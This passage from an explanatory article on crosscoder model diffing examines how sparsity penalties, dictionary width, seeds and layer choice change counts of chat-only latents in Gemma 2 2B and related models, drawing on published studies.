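# How dictionary size, sparsity, random seed and layer change counts of new features in chat models

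## What is being counted when a study reports new chat features?

Model diffing is the study of how further training changes a neural network's internals. Researchers most often use it to compare a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, with a chat model built from it. The chat model starts from the base model's weights and learns to follow instructions and hold conversations in a second, much shorter round of training called chat tuning. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for what chat tuning adds to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among other things, they found internal signals for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences.

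Studies that compare a chat model with its base model often report how many features exist only in the chat model. To get this number, researchers train a separate network on the internal activity of both models, obtain a long list of elements from it, and count the elements that seem specific to the chat model. The meaning of the number therefore depends on how the separate network works.

### Activations and superposition

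A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds something to them. The values after a given layer are the token's activation vector at that layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and its list has 2,304 entries, so a ten-token sentence produces ten vectors of 2,304 numbers at every layer. Chat tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so a researcher can feed the same text to the base and chat models and compare their vectors for any token.

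Single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks store each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and store many more concepts than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The further a vector points along a concept's direction, the more of that concept it carries. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. Because such directions overlap slightly, reading off one concept also picks up traces of others. This interference stays tolerable as long as only a few of the stored concepts apply to any one token.

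Both parts are working hypotheses. Minder and colleagues list them as the assumptions behind this whole family of methods, so a count of features depends on them too.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is roughly the right picture, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long unknown list, and the task is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this for one model at one layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of strengths f, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

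f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here W and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and the function σ sets negative values to zero, so most strengths in f are exactly zero. Each position in f, together with its column in D, is one latent. The strength at that position is the latent's activation on this token, and the column is its direction. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results.

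Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty for using too many latents or using them too strongly. A heavier penalty gives reconstructions that use fewer latents but are less accurate. The objective does not involve meaning, so researchers assign meanings afterwards by reading the passages on which a latent is most active and guessing what they have in common, or by having a language model guess.

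### The crosscoder

An SAE trained only on the chat model gives a list of that model's latents but doesn't show which ones existed before chat tuning. One could train a second SAE on the base model and try to match the two lists, but independently trained dictionaries rarely match closely. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary, which they called a crosscoder, on several sets of activations at once, such as those of a base and a chat model.

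A researcher runs the same text through both models and records, for each token, the base vector h and the chat vector h′ at the same layer. One encoder reads both. For latent number j it computes a single activation:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·h + e′ⱼ·h′ + bⱼ)

The encoder has separate weights for each model (eⱼ and e′ⱼ), but their contributions are summed before the function ReLU sets negative values to zero. The two models thus share one activation per latent. Two decoders then rebuild the two vectors from the same activations, using different directions:

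ĥ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + c

ĥ′ = Σ fⱼd′ⱼ + c′

Suppose latent j has activation fⱼ = 20 on some token, its chat direction d′ⱼ has length 1.0 and its base direction dⱼ has length 0.3. The latent adds a vector of length 20 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 6 to the base reconstruction. Because both reconstructions use the same fⱼ, any difference between the models must appear in the lengths or orientations of the decoder directions.

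The training loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity term:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + μ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

The factor μ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. This is the original L1 version; a later alternative, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. Apart from the sparsity term, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the two vectors laid end to end. The sparsity term matters because it adds the two decoder lengths separately. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from the same group at Anthropic, that a single length computed over both decoders together does not produce latents exclusive to one model. So the split into shared and exclusive latents depends in part on a modelling decision made before training.

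### Describing a trained dictionary

Published crosscoders differ in size and quality, and a handful of figures describe them.

The dictionary width is the total number of latents, and the expansion factor is that width divided by the length of one model's activation vector. Minder and colleagues used a width of 73,728 on Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have length 2,304, so their expansion factor was 32. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) released an earlier crosscoder on the same two models with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. It has 16,384 latents, an expansion factor of about 7.

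L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Minder and colleagues aimed for an L0 of 100, so roughly one latent in 740 is active on a typical token. The smaller crosscoder has an L0 of 81.

The fraction of variance explained measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, by comparing its squared error with that of always guessing the average activation vector. Perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and doing no better than the average scores 0 percent. Kissane and colleagues report about 78 percent for each model. Minder and colleagues reached 87.6 percent on held-out text with their BatchTopK crosscoder. Whatever is in the remaining 12 percent has no latent, so a count of latents cannot include it.

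Dead latents are those that never, or almost never, activate on held-out text, so a dictionary's nominal width can overstate the number of latents available to represent anything. After the first pass through the training data, about 5,750 of the 73,728 latents (7.8 percent) in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues were dead.

### The relative norm difference

To sort latents into shared and exclusive ones, researchers compare the lengths (norms) of each latent's two decoder directions. If the base model has no use for a latent, training has no reason to give it a long base direction. The comparison yields a score from 0 to 1, the relative norm difference:

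relative norm difference = ½ × (1 + (chat norm − base norm) / larger of the two norms)

The latent from before has a chat norm of 1.0 and a base norm of 0.3. The difference, 0.7, divided by the larger norm, 1.0, is 0.7. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a score of 0.85. The score would be 1 if the base norm were zero and 0.5 if the two norms were equal.

Minder and colleagues classify a latent as chat-only if its value is between 0.9 and 1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is between 0 and 0.1. The example, at 0.85, falls into none of these classes, so it would be missing from a table of chat-only latents even though it leans strongly towards the chat model.

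A latent scores 0.9 when its base direction is one fifth as long as its chat direction, so a "chat-only" latent can still have a short base direction. A latent is "shared" when the shorter of the two norms is at least four fifths of the longer. The distribution of scores need not be centred on the middle of the scale. Minder and colleagues observe larger activation norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which shifts the whole distribution towards the chat end.

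Other groups use a different score under a similar name. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide one norm by the sum of both. On that scale the example latent scores 0.77, and a score of 0.9 requires a base direction one ninth as long as the chat direction. Two papers can therefore both report latents "above 0.9" while using different scores.

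### Anthropic's note of October 2024

The idea of comparing models in this way predates the tool. Lindsey and colleagues trace it to OpenAI's Clarity team, which formulated the problem of model diffing in 2018 with safety reviews in mind. The idea was that auditors might review what had changed since the last model they examined, just as programmers review changes to software. But auditors had no way to list those changes.

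Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the crosscoder note on 25 October 2024. Most of it is about following one concept through the layers of a single model. The part on model diffing describes one experiment, in which the researchers trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle-layer residual streams of the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which it was tuned. They then plotted the relative norms of each latent's decoder directions in the two models. They expected, or at least hoped for, some separation between shared and model-specific latents. The latents separated sharply into three clusters, one where the two norms were similar and one at each extreme.

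Each outer cluster held between four and five thousand latents, or about half a percent of the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues interpreted these as features that fine-tuning had taught the model or made it forget. Some examples fit this interpretation well. Several latents specific to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude is trained to avoid, and one was active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. In the central cluster, a latent's two decoder directions almost always pointed the same way, which supports the view that a shared latent stands for the same concept in both models. In a few thousand cases the directions had little, no or negative correlation. They suspected that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way in these cases, but did not investigate further.

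The note opens by asking readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting. It describes the model-diffing results as very preliminary, and says that the examples were picked by hand and that most of the model-exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. If nobody can say what most of the four or five thousand latents represent, it is hard to be sure that each one counted stands for something the tuned model learned.

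Kissane and colleagues also found the three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. The imbalance puzzled them because Anthropic's two outer clusters had been about the same size, and they could not tell whether it came from Gemma or from their own training setup. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding near-equal numbers of features exclusive to each side in Anthropic's models. But when they built synthetic data with known numbers of exclusive features, the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions. They concluded that the balance probably came from their models or training setup rather than from the crosscoder method. When they removed chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20 percent, even though the two language models had not changed.

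### Latents and features

A latent is an element of a trained dictionary, while a feature, in the sense that matters for chat tuning, is something the language model itself represents and uses. Leask and colleagues make this distinction in their glossary, defining a latent as a learned feature of the SAE "rather than a feature of the data". Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. Anthropic's notes use "features" for the elements of the dictionary, which makes it easy to read "4,000 model-specific features" as 4,000 things the model acquired.

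Even a well-trained dictionary can use several latents for what one might call a single feature. Leask and colleagues give a toy example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can store six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can store nine latents, one for every combination, and needs only one. The sparsity term therefore favours the larger dictionary. The count is six or nine for the same data, depending on the dictionary. Something similar may be happening in the Gemma crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. It has four chat-only latents for kinds of request that the model tends to refuse, including harmful instructions and stereotypes about groups of people, and a fifth that becomes active once the model has refused. We cannot tell from the number of latents whether chat tuning added one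 refusal feature, added five, or merely attached refusals to categories that the base model already had.

That last possibility is serious because a crosscoder gives each latent one activation for both models, so it cannot represent well a concept that both models have but apply on different occasions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this with synthetic data in which the two models shared all their concepts and differed only in how often a concept was active in both at once. The crosscoder represented the concepts that rarely overlapped in this way as latents exclusive to one model, and it did this for both models. Minder and colleagues list among the main limits of their own work that they cannot distinguish a latent that is new after chat tuning from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted.

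Jiralerspong and Bricken found other kinds of errors when they compared several crosscoder designs on data generated from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model or the other. Some of the latents identified as exclusive represented shared concepts, and some matched no concept at all. In their preferred design, the researcher fixes the share of exclusive latents before training, at 5 percent in the main experiment. That can be a sensible way to search for differences, but because the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents, it gives no information about the models.

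The gap between latents and features opens at several points where the researcher has to choose:

- The sparsity rule and its strength decide whether a weak base direction survives training or shrinks to nothing.
- The cut-off on the relative norm difference decides which latents enter the count. Applying their own cut-offs to the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released, Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only latents where its makers had put the figure at about 225.
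- The width decides how finely the dictionary divides a concept and how many concepts it misses altogether.
- The random seed sets the starting weights, and two runs with identical settings can end in different dictionaries.
- The layer decides which concepts are present to be found. In a crosscoder trained across all the layers of an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues saw most latents peak at a particular layer and fade before and after it.
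- The pair of models fixes how much tuning there was to detect, and of what kind.
- The training text decides what the dictionary has room for. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official chat format, with its template tokens marking the turns of user and model, because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues, who used the format, found that 40 percent of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on those tokens, and they suggest the missing format as one reason why the earlier crosscoder had learned fewer chat-only latents.

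## How does the sparsity penalty change the count?

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with an L1 penalty and the other with BatchTopK. Both had 73,728 latents and a target L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134.

| Class | Relative norm difference | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
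|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| All others | between the classes, or dead | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Both columns compare the same two language models. Counting each chat-only latent as something that chat tuning added would give about 24 times as many additions in the L1 column as in the BatchTopK column. The ratio of chat-only to base-only latents also differs, at roughly 2 for the L1 crosscoder and 27 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. The training setup alone can therefore change this ratio by a factor of twelve, which is relevant to the imbalance that puzzled Kissane and colleagues in their own Gemma crosscoder.

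### Training the two crosscoders

Both crosscoders read the residual stream after layer 13 of 26, where Minder and colleagues expected the richest representations. Both were trained on two passes through a mixture of web pages and chat transcripts. For the L1 crosscoder, the researchers set the penalty weight μ to 0.04 on the first pass, which gave an L0 (average number of active latents) of about 112, and raised it to 0.041 on the second pass to reduce L0. BatchTopK needs no such tuning because the researcher sets L0 directly, in this case with k = 100.

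On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explains 83.6 percent of the variance in the base model's activations and 84.9 percent in the chat model's. The BatchTopK crosscoder explains more, 88.1 and 87.0 percent respectively, so poorer reconstruction cannot be the reason it has so few chat-only latents.

The two runs differ mainly in their sparsity rule, but they also differ in other ways. The decoder norms started at 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and at 1.0 in the BatchTopK crosscoder, and Minder and colleagues describe this setting as crucial for convergence. BatchTopK training also includes an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents by making them reconstruct some of the error that the active latents leave behind. The table compares only one run of each kind. These factors could explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain most of it, since the L1 crosscoder also has far more chat-only latents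 in the two Llama pairs that the researchers tried.

In both runs, every latent started with the same weights for both models, so its relative norm difference was exactly 0.5. A latent becomes chat-only when training shortens its base direction relative to its chat direction. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this can happen with the L1 penalty even when the base model uses the concept.

### Complete Shrinkage

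The first, Complete Shrinkage, happens when the sparsity penalty pushes a latent's base direction to zero because the base model uses the concept, but more weakly than the chat model does.

A small calculation shows the mechanism. The numbers are invented for illustration. Take a concept that lies along the same direction in both models, with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. One latent represents it and has activation 1 whenever the concept is present. For each model, let s be the concept's true strength, d the latent's decoder norm and w the weight of the penalty. With squared error, the part of the loss that depends on d is

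(s − d)² + w·d

The first term is smallest when d equals s, and the second term shrinks as d gets shorter. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

d = s − w/2

The penalty reduces both norms by w/2. If the result would be negative, the best choice is d = 0. The reduction is proportionally small for a norm of 1.0 and large for a norm of 0.3.

| Penalty weight w | Base norm | Chat norm | Relative norm difference | In the chat-only count? |
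|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.85 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.87 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.875 | 0.90 | at the cut-off |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.94 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | yes |

In every row, the base model uses the concept 30 percent as strongly as the chat model, and only the penalty weight w, which the researcher sets, changes. A concept with chat strength 1 is counted as chat-only when its base strength is at most 0.2 + 0.4w. This limit is 0.2 without a penalty and 0.36 at w = 0.4, so at w = 0.4 the count also includes every concept with a base strength between 0.2 and 0.36.

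The deduction is a fixed amount, so it affects faint concepts most. Suppose the concept were ten times as strong in both models, 10 and 3 instead of 1.0 and 0.3. At w = 0.4 the norms would be 9.8 and 2.8 and the score 0.86, which is below the cut-off. The faint version scores 0.94. The chat-only class of an L1 crosscoder should therefore contain many concepts that are weak in both models and somewhat weaker in the base model. Gemma's chat version has larger activation norms than its base version, so the base side will more often be the weaker one. This may partly explain why the L1 crosscoder has more chat-only than base-only latents.

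The deduction is constant because the penalty adds the two decoder norms, so it pulls the base norm toward zero with the same strength however short that norm gets. Minder and colleagues compare this with a penalty on the joint length of the two directions, √(d² + d′²), whose pull on the base norm is proportional to that norm's share of the joint length. With norms of 0.3 and 1.0, the pull is about 29 percent as strong as under the sum. It weakens further as the base norm shrinks, so a base norm that helps reconstruction at all never reaches zero. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum for this reason. They suggest the joint length when finding model-specific features is not important, and note that it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 over the whole dictionary. The sum can set the base norm of a truly exclusive latent to exactly zero, but it also does this to some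 latents that are not exclusive.

The calculation uses the squared error from Lindsey and colleagues. The loss printed in Minder and colleagues' paper instead uses the unsquared length of each error vector, weighted by one half. Similar reasoning then gives a deduction of 2μ times that length. At μ = 0.041, a concept gets no base direction if its contribution to the base model's activations is less than about 8 percent of the length of the error. This figure is rough because it assumes that the rest of the error is unrelated to the concept.

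The scores in the finished dictionaries fit this account. Minder and colleagues list the relative norm difference and rank of some interpretable latents. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latent ranked 1,963rd scores 0.964, so more than half of the 3,176 chat-only latents have a base direction less than about 7 percent as long as the chat direction. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the highest-ranked latent scores 0.953, which corresponds to a base direction about 9 percent as long. The L1 crosscoder therefore has nearly two thousand latents with a smaller base norm, relative to the chat norm, than any latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

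Without a penalty on norms, the count can also be too low, because nothing pushes a useless base direction the last part of the way to zero. A concept that is new in the chat model may then score 0.88 and miss the cut-off, so 134 may not be the correct count either.

Researchers already knew of the underlying effect from single-model SAEs, where they call it shrinkage or feature suppression. An L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a concept is present, so its reconstruction is slightly too weak. A crosscoder has two decoders, and unequal shrinkage between them can move a latent from one class to another. If the base direction has shrunk to zero, the concept is missing from the base reconstruction and must appear in the base model's reconstruction error, where Latent Scaling can detect it.

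### Latent Decoupling

The second mechanism, Latent Decoupling, can produce a false chat-only latent even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Take a concept with strength 1 in both, along the same direction and on the same tokens. The crosscoder can store it as one shared latent, or as a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together. With activation 1, the L1 cost, leaving out the weight μ, is:

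One shared latent: 1 × (1 + 1) = 2

Two one-model latents: 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2

The two reconstructions are identical as well, so the total loss is the same and does not push training toward either solution. The first solution adds no chat-only latents, while the second adds one chat-only latent and one base-only latent even though the models do not differ at all.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that, in a crosscoder spanning several layers, the L1 penalty's sum of decoder norms approximates a count of the combinations of feature and layer in use. With two models, it approximates a count of the combinations of latent and model. One shared latent makes two such combinations, as do two one-model latents, so the penalty is about the same in both cases.

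BatchTopK instead limits the number of active latents, to an average of 100 per token. On a token where the concept is present, the shared latent uses one of these places and the pair uses two. The pair leaves less room for other latents, which makes the overall reconstruction worse.

The chat and base models may use a concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Suppose both models use it on 60 tokens, only the chat model uses it on another 20, and only the base model uses it on a further 20. Minder and colleagues argue that the most interpretable solution would have three latents, one for each case. But two latents can also represent the concept, one for all the chat model's uses and one for all the base model's uses.

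| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which each is active | shared 60, chat-only 20, base-only 20 | chat-only 80, base-only 80 |
| L1 cost | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Active latents summed over tokens | 100 | 160 |
| Dictionary entries used | 3 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is again equal, and the two-latent solution frees a dictionary entry for something else. BatchTopK favours the three-latent solution as long as the dictionary has a spare entry, so the outcome depends partly on dictionary size. In this example, both solutions contain exactly one chat-only latent, so the count is the same, but the latent represents something different in each. In the three-latent solution, it is active when only the chat model uses the concept. In the two-latent solution, the base model also uses the concept on 60 of the 80 tokens where the "chat-only" latent is active.

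To see whether this happens in a real dictionary, the researchers compared the chat direction of every chat-only latent in the L1 crosscoder with the base direction of every base-only latent. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

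They then checked whether the two latents in each pair are active together. They took the tokens on which at least one latent was above 70 percent of the pair's maximum activation and computed the fraction on which the other was below 30 percent. This fraction is 0 if the two always fire together and 1 if they never do. About 60 percent of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, a few of them almost exclusively so. The others overlapped substantially.

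The overlapping pairs are the clearest cases of Latent Decoupling. The pairs that rarely overlap look more like existing concepts that chat tuning repurposed.

The 109 pairs show that Latent Decoupling occurs, but they involve at most 3.4 percent of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, so they cannot by themselves explain why it has so many. The base reconstruction may also rebuild a concept from several latents, none of which closely resembles the chat-only latent, and a search for matching directions would miss this. Latent Scaling does not need a matching latent, and most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents fail it.

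The BatchTopK crosscoder has only five base-only latents, so comparing its chat-only latents with those alone would have meant little. Minder and colleagues compared them with every latent that scored below 0.6, which includes nearly all the shared latents, and found no pair with a similarity above 0.9.

### The bias of BatchTopK towards shared latents

BatchTopK multiplies each latent's activation on each token by the sum of the latent's two decoder norms. In a batch of n inputs, it keeps the activations with the n × k highest products and sets the rest to zero. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch. Since the loss does not penalize decoder norms, the concept with strengths 0.3 and 1.0 can keep its full base norm. Its score stays at 0.85, as in the first row of the shrinkage table, and it is not counted as new.

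But the selection step also has a bias in the opposite direction, because it counts a shared latent's benefit to both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 for each model, 1.2 in total, and another latent that reduces it by 1.0 for only one model. BatchTopK selects the shared latent, even though the other would reduce the chat model's loss more. It may therefore leave out some genuine chat-only latents, which represent concepts that chat tuning added.

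The researchers tried to remove this bias by running the selection separately for each model, with a budget of k latents per model, ranked only by that model's decoder norm. In the example, the selection for the chat model would now favor the latent worth 1.0 over the one worth 0.6. As they expected, this crosscoder had more chat-only latents than the standard version. But it also had more Latent Decoupling, and after they applied their tests, it had no more chat-specific latents than the standard version. They concluded that the preference for shared latents helps keep out false chat-only latents.

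This may be because separate budgets don't favor a shared latent over a pair of model-specific ones. A shared latent takes one place in the base model's budget and one in the chat model's. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together also take one place in each. The L1 penalty is likewise equal for the two options.

A second variant kept a single selection but ranked latents by the joint length of their two decoder directions instead of the sum of their lengths. This can reverse the ranking. A shared latent with a length of 0.6 in each model has a sum of 1.2, which places it above a one-model latent of length 1.0, but its joint length is only √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.85, which places it below. This variant did not produce more chat-specific latents either. Minder and colleagues report both outcomes without counts, so we know the direction of the effect for separate selection but not its size.

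The bias may have another drawback, hidden among the shared latents. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 percent of shared latents have base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61 percent in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The BatchTopK crosscoder therefore has about 24,000 latents that are classed as shared based on the lengths of their base and chat directions, even though those directions differ noticeably. The L1 crosscoder has about 5,400.

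Some of these may be concepts that chat tuning altered without making them stronger or weaker. Others may be two different concepts merged into one latent. If a new concept in the chat model tends to appear on the same tokens as a concept found only in the base model, a single latent with two unrelated directions can represent both. It takes up one place instead of two, and its relative norm difference would be close to 0.5. This would be Latent Decoupling in reverse, and it would remove a real chat-only concept from the count. The directions may also be noisier without a norm penalty. The researchers say they left the shared latents relatively unexplored, so it is not clear how much each explanation contributes.

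More recent crosscoders have mostly kept BatchTopK. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, gives shrinkage and Latent Decoupling under L1 as its reasons for using it. Others add something to counter the pull towards shared latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, with ordinary dense ones. Its crosscoder reserves a group of latents as shared and penalises them at a tenth to a fifth of the weight applied to the rest. This is meant to make the reserved latents, rather than the exclusive ones, capture what the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken, whose preferred design fixes the share of exclusive latents in advance, also use BatchTopK, with k = 200, and rescale the activations beforehand so that both models contribute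 equally. Each of these choices can also change the count.

### The form of the penalty and its strength

The Gemma comparison varies the form of the sparsity rule and holds its strength at an L0 of about 100. μ sets the strength of the L1 penalty, and k sets it for BatchTopK.

Even at the same L0, an L1 crosscoder that splits many concepts into chat-only and base-only latents represents fewer distinct concepts per token than a BatchTopK crosscoder. Each split concept uses two active latents on a token, whereas the BatchTopK crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent.

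The mechanisms described so far suggest that stronger sparsity would have opposite effects under L1 and BatchTopK. With L1, a larger μ lowers L0 and shrinks every decoder norm more, so a larger share of the surviving latents should cross the 0.9 threshold. A very heavy penalty would also kill many latents, so the number of chat-only latents could fall even as their share rose. With BatchTopK, a smaller k leaves fewer places for active latents. Shared latents tend to take those places, so the number of chat-only latents should fall. A larger k leaves room for more one-model latents, some of them real and some of them halves of decoupled pairs, which fit more easily within the larger limit.

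These are predictions from the loss functions, and no published experiment appears to have tested them. A test would train crosscoders on one base model and its chat version at several values of L0, with everything else fixed, and count the chat-only latents at each. Minder and colleagues used a single L0 for each sparsity rule on each pair of models, and they state that they cannot say what effect width and sparsity have. Comparing their L1 crosscoder with that of Kissane and colleagues, which has an L0 of 81 and 265 chat-only latents under the same cut-off, doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the two also differ in width and training text.

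*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) comes closest to a sweep. It trained 48 variants on a pair of models that differ by reinforcement learning for tool use. Twelve were ordinary crosscoders, and 36 had a fixed partition that reserved 3, 5 or 10 percent of the dictionary for each model. The variants also differed in dictionary size, in k, and in whether exclusive latents carried a magnitude penalty of 0.001 or none. The penalty was meant to test whether exclusive latents represent anything they can or only what shared latents cannot. Each variant trained for 9,000 steps on batches of 1,024, or about 9 million activation pairs, less than a tenth of the training data for the Gemma crosscoders. The aim was to find settings that isolate one capability in one latent, which is a different task from counting what chat tuning adds. Reinforcement learning for tool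 use may also change a model in different ways than chat tuning does.

### When L0 is too low

Research on single-model SAEs gives some idea of how a badly chosen L0 affects a dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a right value and that most SAEs in common use are below it, although researchers have mostly treated L0 as a free choice.

The first experiments used artificial data with known concepts. The smallest experiment had five concepts, with two active on average, and the fifth tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 that started from the correct solution moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four concepts each absorbed part of the fifth. If the fifth concept instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, those latents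 absorbed a negative amount of it.

In a larger experiment with 50 concepts, 11 of them active on average, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. An L0 of 18 also led to mixing but left many latents correct. When an SAE may use too few latents per token, a latent reconstructs better if it includes a bit of whatever usually accompanies its concept. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so an SAE that starts with the correct dictionary can still move away from it during training.

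Nobody knows the true L0 for real language models, so the researchers used two indirect measures. The first is the average cosine similarity between the decoder directions of different latents, which should rise when latents mix the same concepts. The second is sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents can classify text, across more than 100 tasks. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B at layer 5 and on Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the L0 where the similarity between latents began to climb steeply. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, next to the layer that the crosscoders read, the similarity for BatchTopK SAEs was also lowest at an L0 of about 200.

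At layer 5, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at picking the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single value suits every latent.

If a figure near 200 carried over to crosscoders, the Gemma crosscoders' L0 of 100 would be well below it. It may not carry over exactly, because a crosscoder has to describe two models with one set of active latents, and those on Gemma have more than twice as many latents as these SAEs. Still, the kind of error that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe could lower the count of new features. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and is absent from the base model. Because L0 is too low, its latent also absorbs 0.3 of a different concept that both models share and that often occurs alongside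 it. If the two concepts are perpendicular, the chat direction has length √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04 and the base direction has length 0.3. The relative norm difference is then 0.86, so the latent drops out of the chat-only class even though its concept is new. Absorbing slightly more than 0.2 of the shared concept is enough for this to happen.

Such mixing may also be one reason no latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder scores above 0.953. Another possible reason is that nothing pushes base norms to reach zero. A sweep over L0 could help separate the two, since the effect of mixing should weaken as L0 approaches the right value. The sweep would need little compute. Minder and colleagues report that training one crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B takes about ten hours on a single A100 GPU, so five values of k would take about fifty hours.

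## How are false chat-only latents detected, and where is the line drawn?

The decoder norms of a chat-only latent look the same whether the base model lacks the concept or the latent is a product of Complete Shrinkage or Latent Decoupling. Telling these cases apart requires the activations of both language models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called Latent Scaling in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, the first version of their paper on Gemma 2 2B. The test measures how strongly a latent's chat direction appears in each model's activations on the tokens where the latent is active.

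### Fitting a scale factor

Take a latent with chat direction d and activation fᵢ on token i, and a target vector yᵢ for every token, such as the base model's activation. Latent Scaling finds the one number β, the same for all tokens, that brings β·fᵢ·d closest to the targets:

minimise Σ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

β = Σ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ fᵢ²)

The product d · yᵢ measures how far the target extends along the latent's chat direction. The researchers compute β once with base targets and once with chat targets, always using the chat direction, and divide:

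ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the concept is almost absent from the base model wherever the latent is active, while a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models.

Minder and colleagues explain β with a simplified case. Suppose the direction has length 1, the latent's activation is either 0 or 1, and the target contains the concept either with strength α or not at all. The formula then reduces to

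β = α × (share of the latent's active tokens on which the target contains the concept)

For example, suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens and the concept is present at strength 1 in the chat model on all of them, so the chat fit is 1. The base fit is 0.3 if the base model contains the concept at full strength on 30 of those tokens, and also if it contains the concept at strength 0.3 on all 100. The ratio therefore cannot distinguish a concept that the base model uses less often from one that it uses more weakly.

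The formula weights each token by the square of the latent's activation. Suppose a latent has activation 10 on ten tokens and activation 1 on a hundred others, and the base model matches the chat model on the hundred weak tokens but lacks the concept on the ten strong ones. The base fit is 100/1,100, or 0.09, so the latent looks almost entirely new, although the base model uses the concept on 91 percent of the tokens where the latent is active.

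The researchers fitted these factors on 50 million tokens of web and chat text. As a check on the L1 crosscoder, they measured how much each fit reduced the squared error for the base model relative to the chat model. This second ratio correlated strongly with ν.

### Separate ratios for the two artefacts

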